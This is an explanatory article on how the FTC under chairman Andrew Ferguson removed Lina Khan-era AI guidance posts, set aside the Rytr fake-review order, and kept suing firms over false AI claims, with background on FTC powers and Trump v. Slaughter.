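# Andrew Ferguson's FTC and the reversal of Lina Khan's AI guidance and enforcement

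## The FTC's role in AI under Khan and the change of leadership

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and shares the enforcement of federal competition law with the Justice Department. Congress has passed no general AI law. Under Lina Khan, its chair from June 2021 to January 2025, the agency applied its older, broader powers to AI. It sued companies that it accused of deceiving customers and studied the deals between AI developers and the largest technology firms. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner whom President Donald Trump made chairman in January 2025, had promised to reverse much of Khan's program. Since then the agency has removed AI posts from its website, cancelled its settlement with the AI writing service Rytr and opened an inquiry into "censorship" by technology platforms. It has also continued to sue companies for misleading people about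 AI, so observers disagree about how much it has deregulated. Lawyers at Proskauer, who reviewed Ferguson's record across all industries in June 2026, thought he had neither fully kept nor dismantled Khan's docket.

### Powers and procedure

Five commissioners head the FTC. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them to staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). No more than three may come from one party, so a full commission usually has three members from the president's party and two from the other. The president chooses the chair from the sitting members, with no second Senate vote.

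The commissioners decide by majority whether to sue, settle, adopt a rule or cancel an old order, and a tie defeats the proposal. The chair has only one vote but much more influence than the other commissioners. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Insight Into the Upcoming New Administration’s Antitrust Policy* (2025) explains that the chair sets the agenda, allocates money and directs the staff toward particular companies or conduct. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) added that a chair can close investigations and stop work on unfinished rules alone, even when the commission is evenly split. The agency is small for its remit. In written testimony to House appropriators in May 2025, Ferguson (2025) put its budget at $425.7 million and its staff at 1,221.

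Most of the AI cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices and unfair methods of competition. For acts or practices, unfairness and deception are separate tests.

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone. For example, a shop deceives its customers if it sells a jacket as waterproof and the jacket soaks through in light rain.

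A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Suppose a phone company adds small charges to its customers' bills for services nobody ordered. Each customer loses only a few dollars, but the total is large, most customers will not notice the charges in time to avoid them, and only the company benefits.

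The FTC issues several kinds of document, which differ in legal force. The weakest is guidance, posts and statements that explain how the agency reads the law but create no new duties. Staff write much of it, and the chair, who directs the staff, can have a post published or taken down without a commission vote. A policy statement carries more weight because the commissioners adopt it to say how they intend to apply the law. It is still not a binding rule, so departing from it is not in itself a violation, as breaking Section 5 is, and a judge is free to disagree with it.

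The FTC opens a case with a complaint, which the commissioners vote to issue when they have reason to believe that a company has broken the law. The complaint contains only allegations, which the FTC must then prove before a judge, but most companies settle first. In a consent order, the company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting wrongdoing. These restrictions bind only that company, often for 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but each breach of an order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. The commissioners can later vote to set aside, or cancel, an order.

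Guidance and settlements have more influence than their formal status suggests, because lawyers read them to work out what the agency will pursue next. Ferguson objected to this while in the minority. In one opinion covered by WSGR's survey, he accused Khan's majority of bringing novel theories in cases it knew would settle, then "relying on those unadjudicated complaints as a form of precedent." In another, on franchise contracts, he described an "ostensibly nonbinding" policy statement as a way to make rules without the required procedure. His own commission proposed a policy statement on AI in 2026.

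### Khan's AI program

Khan held that existing law already covered AI, and her staff explained this in posts for businesses. One from February 2023, "Keep your AI claims in check," warned advertisers against exaggerating what an AI product could do, or calling a product AI when it wasn't. Other posts dealt with voice cloning, chatbots and openly published models, and some of these were among the posts that later disappeared. The commission also used the unfairness test in December 2023, when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

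In its competition work, Khan's FTC examined investments in the leading AI developers. In January 2024, it demanded information from the five companies behind three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google's parent Alphabet with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. The FTC put the total investment in the partnerships at more than $20 billion.

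The staff report came out on January 17, 2025, three days before Khan lost the chair. According to the FTC summary, the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and certain consultation rights, and the developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff also listed "areas to watch," including that the partnerships might make it harder for rivals to obtain computing power and engineers, or make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider. All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report.

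The best-known part of the program was Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases that the FTC announced on September 25, 2024. Four concerned what companies had said about their own products:

- DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human one, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
- Ascend Ecom promised buyers that its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC put their losses at $25 million or more.
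- Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training courses and ready-made "AI-powered" online shops with similar promises of income.
- FBA Machine, which the FTC had already sued that June, guaranteed income from AI-run shops and, by the agency's account, took more than $15.9 million from customers.

Announcing the sweep, Khan said "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The fifth case, against Rytr, concerned what users might do with its tool, which could write customer reviews. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted with the Democrats in the first four cases and against them on Rytr. Even under Khan, then, the parties agreed that a company may not lie about its AI, but they disagreed about whether the law applies to a toolmaker whose customers might use its product to deceive people.

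### What Ferguson said before taking over

Ferguson, a former solicitor general of Virginia who had worked for the Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell, joined the commission in April 2024. His votes were more mixed than his later campaign for the chair would suggest. He backed a case against Evolv, which sold an AI weapons scanner, because he saw it as an ordinary false-advertising case. He also backed a case against IntelliVision, a facial recognition company that had advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Pick Wants to Avoid AI Crackdown, Target ‘Censorship’* (2024), he added that his vote did not commit the FTC to defining bias as unequal results across race and sex.

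The campaign document is a single page, written about Ferguson in the third person and addressed in effect to Trump's transition team. It leaked in early December 2024, and The Intercept (2024) credits Punchbowl News with the first report. Gizmodo's *Trump’s Pick for FTC Chair is Ready to Undo the Good Things* reproduces the opening, which recommends him for "impeccable legal credentials" and "proven loyalty" to Trump, and notes that a sitting commissioner can become chairman on the first day. Trump announced his choice on December 10.

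The memo covers AI briefly. Under the heading of reversing Khan's "anti-business agenda," Ferguson pledged to end the FTC's "attempt to become an AI regulator." He also pledged, in a passage that Truthout quotes, to drop "novel and legally dubious" consumer cases. Perkins Coie's account includes another pledge, to end all initiatives investigating "so-called disinformation, hate speech, or AI bias."

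Ferguson proposed to do more about platforms than Khan had. He would aim antitrust enforcement at large technology companies, above all those "engaged in unlawful censorship," and seek remedies "to make sure large platforms treat all Americans fairly." This reflects a common Republican complaint that social media companies suppress conservative opinion. Ferguson has traced his own views to how platforms moderated posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, including the limits Twitter and Facebook put on a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son.

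These two sets of promises are hard to reconcile. Ferguson wanted the FTC to give up inventive readings of Section 5, but no established reading treated removing a user's post as deceptive or unfair. Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official, told Bloomberg Government that the source of his authority was "a big open question." Mike Masnick was much harsher in Techdirt's *Incoming FTC Chair* (2024), arguing that private companies have a First Amendment right to moderate as they please, that Ferguson almost certainly knew it, and that the plan was to punish Trump's perceived enemies in the name of free speech. John Yun, a law professor and former FTC economist, was more sympathetic. He considered Ferguson unusual for being skeptical of Big Tech while also worrying about smothering new industries. Ferguson connected the two concerns, arguing that hasty AI rules would entrench the incumbents he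 distrusted.

That argument is clearest in his opinion on the AI partnerships report. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the report and, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, praised it for informing Congress and the public about the deals. He wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge the big technology firms had yet faced. He therefore argued that the FTC should not "charge headlong to regulate AI," but should stop those firms from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers.

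Ferguson's dissent covered only the fifth section of the report (not Section 5 of the FTC Act), where staff had set out the areas to watch. The study had taken less than a year and covered three partnerships, and staff had conceded that analyzing the effects on competition was outside its scope. He concluded that they should not have published speculation about the future, and advised readers to skip those pages. His plea that the industry get "the space to realize its full potential" appears in a footnote, where he quotes his earlier dissent in Rytr. The opinion is much more moderate than the memo, and it leaves room for antitrust action in AI.

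In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2025) noted that platforms may use generative AI to moderate content, and that some cloud companies had shown they were willing to censor certain viewpoints. She suggested that the FTC might one day ask whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers restrict speech. The two Republicans had thus begun to extend the complaint about social media to AI before Ferguson became chairman.

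As chairman, Ferguson has kept to the memo's position on regulation, at least in what he says. According to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026), he told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but should not oversee the technology as a whole.

### How control of the commission changed

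Trump named Ferguson chairman on January 20, 2025, and Khan resigned a few weeks later. That left two Republicans and two Democrats, so either side could block the other. In March Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The Senate confirmed a third Republican, Mark Meador, in April, and Holyoak left late in the year to become the U.S. attorney for Utah. Since then Ferguson and Meador have been the only commissioners, with no Democrat to write dissents like those in which Ferguson recorded his objections to Khan.

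On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told federal agencies to review their actions under President Biden's AI order and undo any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, directed the FTC to review Khan-era investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation."

By then the courts were considering whether a president could give the FTC such instructions and fire commissioners who ignored them. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump alleged none of these; he told Slaughter and Bedoya that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld that protection after Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC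 commissioner. She won in the district court in July 2025. In September the Supreme Court let the firing stand while it considered the case. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's objection that the president might now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence."

In its final ruling on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the removal protection and overrule what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The 1935 Court had viewed the FTC as partly a court and partly a legislature, but Roberts noted that the agency now administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, and sues companies on behalf of the United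 States. He called that executive power beyond question. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old precedent for decades and should be able to set reasonable limits on removal. The majority answered that such a test would let Congress take most of the government out of the president's control.

A president can now dismiss a commissioner over a single vote, and that applies to Ferguson as much as to any Democrat. He had shown no attachment to the old arrangement, and his memo referred to "so-called independent" agencies. Tech Policy Press reported that, at a Senate hearing before the ruling, he denied that White House officials had asked him to take up or drop any case but acknowledged discussing policy with them. The FTC released its AI policy statement within days of the ruling. Branch (2026) writes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement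 closely follows the administration's wider AI agenda. The similarity could reflect White House direction, or a chairman who already agreed with the president.

MLex (2026) traces the concentration of power in the chair's office to Khan, whose critics said she kept too much authority for herself. It finds that Ferguson, with one colleague left, sounds more like a chief executive than the first among equals that earlier chairs claimed to be. In November 2026 Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work and publicly defended the Rytr reversal. Mufarrige would be the third commissioner and the third Republican, the most the law allows from one party. The other two seats are empty. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported that the administration was hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress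 in January.

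## The AI posts removed from the FTC website

Ferguson could change what the FTC told businesses about AI without a commission vote. In 2025 the agency took down Khan-era posts in two waves. The first removed four years of posts from its business blog, and the second removed three posts about AI from another part of the site. In one of those three, Khan's staff had argued for openly published AI models, a position the White House itself had recently adopted.

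### What disappeared and when

By March 2025, when Wired reported the first wave of removals, the FTC had taken down more than 300 posts. Wired, as quoted by Common Dreams, said the missing material covered AI and "the agency's landmark privacy lawsuits" against companies like Amazon and Microsoft. One of the AI posts was "The Luring Test," from May 2023, which warned companies against exploiting people's trust in chatbots to steer them into harmful choices. *FTC Warns About AI and the Engineering of Consumer Trust*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, highlighted the staff's statement in that post that they were "focusing intensely" on how companies use AI.

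Wired reported the second wave that October. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, lists the three posts. All of them had appeared on the agency's separate Technology Blog, which is probably why they outlasted the first wave. By Wired's account, their old addresses no longer behaved in the same way:

| Post | Published | Where the address led in October 2025 |
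|---|---|---|
| "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" | October 3, 2023 | The main page of the FTC's Office of Technology |
| "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" | July 10, 2024 | The main page of the FTC's Office of Technology |
| "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" | January 3, 2025 | A "Page not found" error |

The FTC has given no public explanation for either wave.

### The two posts on consumer harm

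The oldest of the three posts, *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* (2023), described complaints that FTC staff had read in the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of consumer reports. Some people objected to how developers build AI, for example by copying material from the web or training models on voice recordings. Others complained about biased or wrong answers, automated customer service that left them no way to appeal, and scams.

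Staff admitted that they had not checked whether the complaints matched real AI products, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Publishes Blog Post Summarizing Consumer Concerns with AI Systems*. The post is therefore evidence of what worried people in 2023, but weak evidence of how often AI harmed them. It contained hardly any legal advice. JD Supra's *Consumers Are Concerned About AI* quotes staff describing their aim as "understanding and preventing harms as this new technology reaches consumers."

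The January 2025 post was much closer to a compliance manual. Staff published the FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) seventeen days before Khan lost the chair. They put speculation about human extinction "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns" and wrote about products already in use, such as customer service chatbots, facial recognition and software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care. Drawing on cases against eleven named companies, they gave four pieces of advice:

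- Test a product before and after releasing it. The FTC had alleged that Rite Aid neither checked the accuracy of its facial recognition beforehand nor tracked false matches once stores were using it.
- Take steps to stop people from using AI for impersonation, fraud, child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent.
- Do not make deceptive claims about AI. One example was accessiBe, which agreed to pay $1 million over what it had said about a tool for making websites accessible.
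- Protect privacy by default. The FTC had accused Amazon of keeping recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely, including children's, and using them to improve its algorithm.

Ferguson did not object to the post's advice on deceptive claims, which staff drew partly from cases he had backed, including Evolv, and from two 2015 cases against apps that claimed to detect melanoma. But two other passages might explain why he would want the post removed. Staff wrote that companies offering AI models "need to assess and mitigate potential downstream harm," which comes close to the idea he had opposed in Rytr, that a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do. They also listed "illegal discrimination" among the harms of AI, and he had pledged to end the agency's work on AI bias.

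### The open-weights post

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model.

FTC staff avoided the more familiar term "open source." Two weeks after the post came out, Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, explained why to startup founders at the investment firm Y Combinator. The software definition "does not translate neatly to AI," she said, so the agency used "open-weights models" for models whose weights are publicly available. A developer can meet this definition while withholding the training data or attaching a license that limits what others may do with the model.

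The post argued mainly by comparing open-weight models to open-source software, which programmers share freely and which now runs much of the internet. Staff thought the history of open-source software showed what open-weight models could do for innovation, competition, consumer choice and costs. They added that some of these models run on a person's own device instead of a company's servers, which can improve privacy and security and makes a model easier to audit.

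Khan explained in her speech that training a large model takes engineers, data and computing power that few companies can afford. A July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $100 million. A startup that builds on an open-weight model avoids that expense and can spend its money on the product. It is also less exposed to a supplier sharply raising its prices for access.

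Staff conceded that the same low costs help criminals. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, quotes their warning about "spam, scams, and other harmful uses." In her speech, Khan mentioned cloned voices and sexual images of real people, including children. She also warned that a developer might publish its weights under a license that prevents others from competing with it, or attract users with an open model and then close it once they depend on it. She compared this with Facebook, which, the FTC alleged, let outside developers build apps on its platform and later restricted those that challenged it.

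Even so, the post concluded that open-weight models could "generally benefit the public," a line that the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, quotes. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* also cites the post but is more cautious. NTIA doubted that published weights would much affect competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because computing power would remain scarce. It expected more benefit for companies that build products on models, but warned that a large number of them could make the industry look more competitive than it was.

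Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, told the commissioners that they were "wise to publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize, open-weight models." He said SB 1047, a California bill, would discourage developers by punishing them for other people's misuse, and he preferred the FTC's existing powers over deception and unfairness. As chairman, Ferguson has taken largely the same position.

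### Why delete a post the White House agreed with?

The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, encourages open-source and open-weight models. It gives one of Khan's reasons, that startups can build on these models without depending on a company that keeps its own closed. It adds that businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to an outside supplier, and that academic researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models, but tells the government to create a supportive environment. Among other tasks, it directs NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

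The two documents differ mainly in their concerns. Khan's staff discussed scams, which the plan's section on open models does not mention. Khan wanted startups to escape the control of the largest American technology companies, while the plan aims to make American models, built on American values, the standard abroad. Neither difference gives the administration much reason to disown the post.

Other officials kept making the competition argument after the post was removed. On September 18, 2025, Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups," according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). She qualified the claim with "if done correctly," much as Khan had qualified hers. Large companies like the argument too, and Microsoft's *Open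 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opens with the same history of open-source software. Douglas Farrar, who had run the FTC's public affairs office under Khan, told Wired he was shocked that Ferguson's agency was so out of step with the White House.

So a disagreement about open-weight models is an unlikely motive for the removals. An objection to the passage on scams is not a convincing motive either, since Ferguson has promised to pursue AI-assisted fraud. A single dead link might be an accident, but two of the three addresses had redirects, which somebody normally has to set up.

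The FTC most likely removed the posts because Khan's staff wrote them. The first wave of removals covered four years of material regardless of subject, including advice on false advertising that Ferguson supports. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* describes the second wave as part of a slow removal of her positions from the agency. Ferguson's earlier objection to nonbinding documents could explain deleting even a post he liked, though his own commission later proposed such a document. These are inferences that an explanation from the FTC could still overturn.

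### Whether the removals broke the law

An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the March removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act. Common Dreams called the removals "potentially illegal." Taking a post off a website does not by itself break either law, though these removals may have been illegal.

The Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any form, that an agency produces in its public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of its policies and decisions. A post explaining how the FTC reads the law clearly qualifies. The agency must preserve such records and may destroy them only on a schedule approved by the National Archives, but the Act does not require it to keep them public. The FTC therefore complied if it stored the posts in its own files. If staff erased the official copies before the schedule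 allowed, they broke the law, even if copies survive elsewhere. No public information shows which happened.

Outsiders would struggle to enforce the Act because the Supreme Court decided in 1980 that private parties cannot sue under it to get records back. Enforcement relies on the head of the agency and the national archivist, who can ask the attorney general to recover missing records.

The Open Government Data Act, which became law in 2019, is a worse fit. It requires agencies to keep an inventory of their data and to publish public data in formats that computers can read. Congress had in mind data like the complaint figures in Consumer Sentinel. The law defines data broadly enough for someone to argue that a blog archive qualifies, but it doesn't clearly require an agency to keep a particular post online.

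Critics might have a stronger case under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to give adequate notice before discontinuing a significant information product. In February 2025 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore web pages they had taken down, after doctors who used them sued partly on that ground. A company suing the FTC would have to show that the missing posts were significant and that it had relied on them, which would be easier to show for 300 posts of business advice than for the three about AI.

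### What changed for companies

Lawyers had relied on the FTC's posts about AI. *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 article in the National Law Review, uses them to trace the agency's position. Some of the advice was routine, such as a reminder not to lie in advertisements, but some went further. In 2021 staff had suggested that an offer of credit could be unfair if it was neutral on its face but discriminatory in effect, and that the FTC would ask whether an algorithm did "more good than harm." The article called this "a very broad interpretation of the law." Ferguson's complaint about informal guidance thus had some basis, though it hardly applies to the routine advice.

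Copies of the removed posts survive, including one of the January 2025 post kept by the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group. Large companies have lawyers who can find the rest, but a small firm that searches only the FTC's website is more likely to miss them. No one can tell from an old copy whether the agency still holds the view in it. According to Wired, FTC leaders under Biden dealt with this by putting warning labels on earlier guidance they disagreed with. Ferguson could have done the same, which would have told companies which parts of Khan's advice he rejected.

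Critics also saw the deletions as a signal that the FTC would enforce the law less. Some companies may well have taken them that way, but the deletions are a poor guide to what the agency will do. The FTC removed advice that Ferguson agreed with along with advice he opposed, so a missing post is not evidence that he has lost interest in its subject.

Removing the posts did not change Section 5. A company that exaggerates what its chatbot can do cannot defend itself by pointing out that the FTC deleted a post telling it not to. The 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which staff cited in the January post, stays in force until the commission repeals it through a formal process. Rite Aid must still obey its order. A later chair could also use Section 5, within the usual time limits, to sue over conduct that occurred while the advice was offline.

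## The Rytr order and the AI enforcement that continued

Cancelling the Rytr settlement, unlike removing the blog posts, released a company from a binding order. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, set the order aside because, they said, Rytr had never broken the law. They promised to keep pursuing people who use AI to deceive, and the following year the FTC opened an investigation of the leading AI developers.

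### What Rytr sold and what the order banned

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, subscribers could choose among 43 "use cases," such as emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 the company added one called "Testimonial & Review." The user picked a language and a tone, entered a product name or a few keywords, and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text, including reviews.

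The FTC objected that the drafts contained details the user had never supplied. Someone who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. A request about a roof inspection produced a review whose narrator claimed to be a roofer and a client of more than two years. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would be lying unless the details happened to be true.

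Later accounts differ on how many reviews people generated, partly because the complaint describes the number in two ways. One sentence refers to "thousands" of reviews by some subscribers and another to "tens of thousands." Ferguson and Meador repeated the lower description when they cancelled the order, while the agency's case page, the FTC's *In the Matter of RYTR LLC*, gives the higher one. The detailed figures in the complaint support the higher:

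- 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each.
- 114 generated more than 1,000 each.
- 630 generated more than 100 each.

One Rytr subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The 24 heaviest users generated more than 240,000 reviews in total. But these were all drafts, and the FTC did not identify any that had been posted.

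The complaint alleged that the feature was an unfair practice and that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. Under the second theory, a firm violates Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive. That theory dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the maker responsible.

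Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on December 16, 2024, barred the company for 20 years from selling or promoting any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. The order included no fine and did not restrict the rest of the writing tool. Rytr could presumably still have sold a general assistant that drafted reviews on request, as long as it did not offer the assistant for that purpose.

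Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointed out that Rytr had already withdrawn the feature. She also thought the ban was too broad even if the company had broken the law, because it made no exception for a review tool with safeguards, such as one that first asked customers about their experiences.

### How the commission cancelled the order

Before changing an order, the FTC normally has to tell the company why and give it 30 days to respond. Rytr consented to the cancellation and waived that right, so nobody in the proceeding defended the order. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the cancellation a rare move, and Inside Privacy identified it as the FTC's first action to implement the AI Action Plan.

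In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador asked whether the facts alleged in the complaint would amount to a violation. They began with the means-and-instrumentalities theory and identified three situations in which courts or the commission had accepted it.

A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on consumers. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr itself had created such material, only that its customers might have. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews." The underlying dispute is over who is responsible for a sentence that a user requests and software writes. Holyoak thought it was the user, who chooses the tone and decides whether to revise or post the draft. But when a user typed "dog shampoo," the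 software added the claim about shedding.

A supplier can also be liable for a product that is inherently deceptive. Courts applied this rule to punch boards, which manufacturers made for shops to use in illegal lotteries. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that a product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive, and they said the complaint had acknowledged such a use, "creating an editable first draft of a review." The paragraph they cite alleges that Rytr's service produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort," and it does not acknowledge a legitimate use. Users could edit the drafts, but Khan's majority had not conceded that this made the feature legitimate.

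The supplier of a product with honest uses can still be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5. In 1963 a court held a clockmaker responsible because it knew that a company licensed to use its trademark was deceiving buyers and did nothing. Ferguson and Meador noted that the complaint never alleged that Rytr had this kind of knowledge, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

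This is their best argument. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that Khan's commission had accepted a similar knowledge requirement only months earlier. Businesses had objected that a proposed rule on impersonation would punish unwitting suppliers. The commission removed that provision and proposed one covering only suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the impersonation.

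However, the gap may reflect how the FTC drafted its complaint more than what Rytr did. Rytr's records showed one subscriber generating 39,200 reviews of replica designer goods in a month, which arguably gave the company reason to know what that subscriber was doing. The FTC could have alleged that Rytr had reason to know, but it didn't.

The commissioners then considered the unfairness charge and found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the feature had injured consumers or was likely to. The complaint alleged that consumers could not have avoided an injury, because the reviews looked authentic. The commissioners did not discuss this allegation, and did not strictly need to, since an unfairness charge fails if any one element is missing.

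On the last element, the benefits, they criticized Khan's majority for offering no evidence that the feature lacked legitimate uses, but they didn't show that anyone had used it honestly. Holyoak had at least described how a dog owner could do so, by reading a draft that mentions shedding, remembering that the shampoo had made it worse, and correcting the review.

The FTC may cancel an order when the public interest requires it, weighing the need for the change against the need to keep the order. Because Ferguson and Meador found that Rytr broke no law, they saw nothing for the order to protect consumers from. They concluded that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, the AI Action Plan's test for past orders.

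They did not estimate the burden, which was probably small for Rytr because the company had dropped the feature and kept the others. Holyoak had worried more that other developers, who read settlements, might abandon useful products for fear of similar treatment. That is plausible, though neither she nor the 2025 order gave an example. The Action Plan gave Ferguson an occasion to cancel the Rytr order, but he had published most of his reasons ten months before it came out.

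### Is a review generator like a pencil?

Ferguson argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper, printers and word processors, because someone could use any of them to write a false review. Khan's majority had alleged that the review feature was different because it had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use."

Ferguson's comparison to a pencil fits Rytr's writing assistant as a whole, which the order did not restrict, better than it fits the review feature, because a pencil does not make up the writer's experience with a roofing company. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the order, emphasized that users did not have to enter anything about their experience of a product. Consumer Reports (2024) likewise told the FTC that Rytr had designed the feature to create unlimited reviews from limited input. In a separate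 article, Truth in Advertising argued that fabricating authentic-sounding reviews was "the very reason" people bought the tool. But as Holyoak noted, subscribers could not buy the review feature separately, so a subscription is weak evidence of what its buyer wanted.

Ferguson's dissent makes a better comparison, to the Betamax video recorder. Many people used it to copy television programs, but in 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony had not violated copyright law by selling it, because it was capable of substantial lawful uses. Ferguson thought Rytr's tool was too, since a customer could enter a few keywords, get a first draft and fix whatever was wrong. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use.

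The Court reached a different result in 2005 in a case about file-sharing software that its makers had distributed to promote infringement. Neither decision interprets Section 5, but together they suggest two gaps in the complaint, which had little about how Rytr promoted the feature and counted only the heaviest users. No customer could have hired enough movers to write 83,000 honest reviews, but no figure shows how many subscribers used the feature once or twice to review something they had bought. Khan's majority therefore alleged more than it could support, while Ferguson's comparison to pencils makes the product look more neutral than it was.

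Consumer advocates who had supported the order were angry that the FTC canceled it. In the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters, director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, called the cancellation "a green light for scammers." He accused the FTC of telling Americans that mass-produced fake reviews are acceptable if a technology company uses AI to make them.

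Christopher Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, defended the decision in the FTC's announcement. He objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner," and said the agency was targeting fraud and "tangible consumer harm." About half an hour later, according to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its consumer review rule, which bans fake reviews and took effect after the FTC filed the Rytr complaint.

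The FTC can still pursue a business that posts fake reviews, so Winters overstated what the decision permits. He had more reason to worry about the companies that supply the tools. Reed Smith described the three situations in the 2025 order as a "clear roadmap" for contesting means-and-instrumentalities charges. If the FTC rarely sues suppliers, it has to find, one by one, the businesses that post fake reviews.

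### The cases against false claims about AI

When they cancelled the Rytr order, Ferguson and Meador wrote that the FTC had held companies accountable for deceiving people about their AI and would continue to. Their only example was DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer." The commission had issued its order against DoNotPay on January 17, 2025, three days before Ferguson became chairman. The order required the company to make a payment, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a human lawyer. Ferguson, who had backed the case, left the order in place.

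The cases Ferguson's own commission brought are better evidence that he meant the promise. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the tool mainly for academic writing, and that it was right only 53 percent of the time in independent testing on general text. The final order, approved that August, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers.

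In March 2025 the FTC announced a lawsuit against Click Profit, which sold online shops and promised that AI would help them earn passive income. The agency alleged that most buyers made little or nothing. Later that year the operators settled and accepted a ban on selling business opportunities. The case closely resembled those against Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine in Khan's Operation AI Comply.

The FTC kept suing over AI after Ferguson took over, but in both cases the company had allegedly lied about its own product. Neither case required Ferguson to decide when a developer is responsible for harm that its AI does to other people, a question the FTC took up in 2026.

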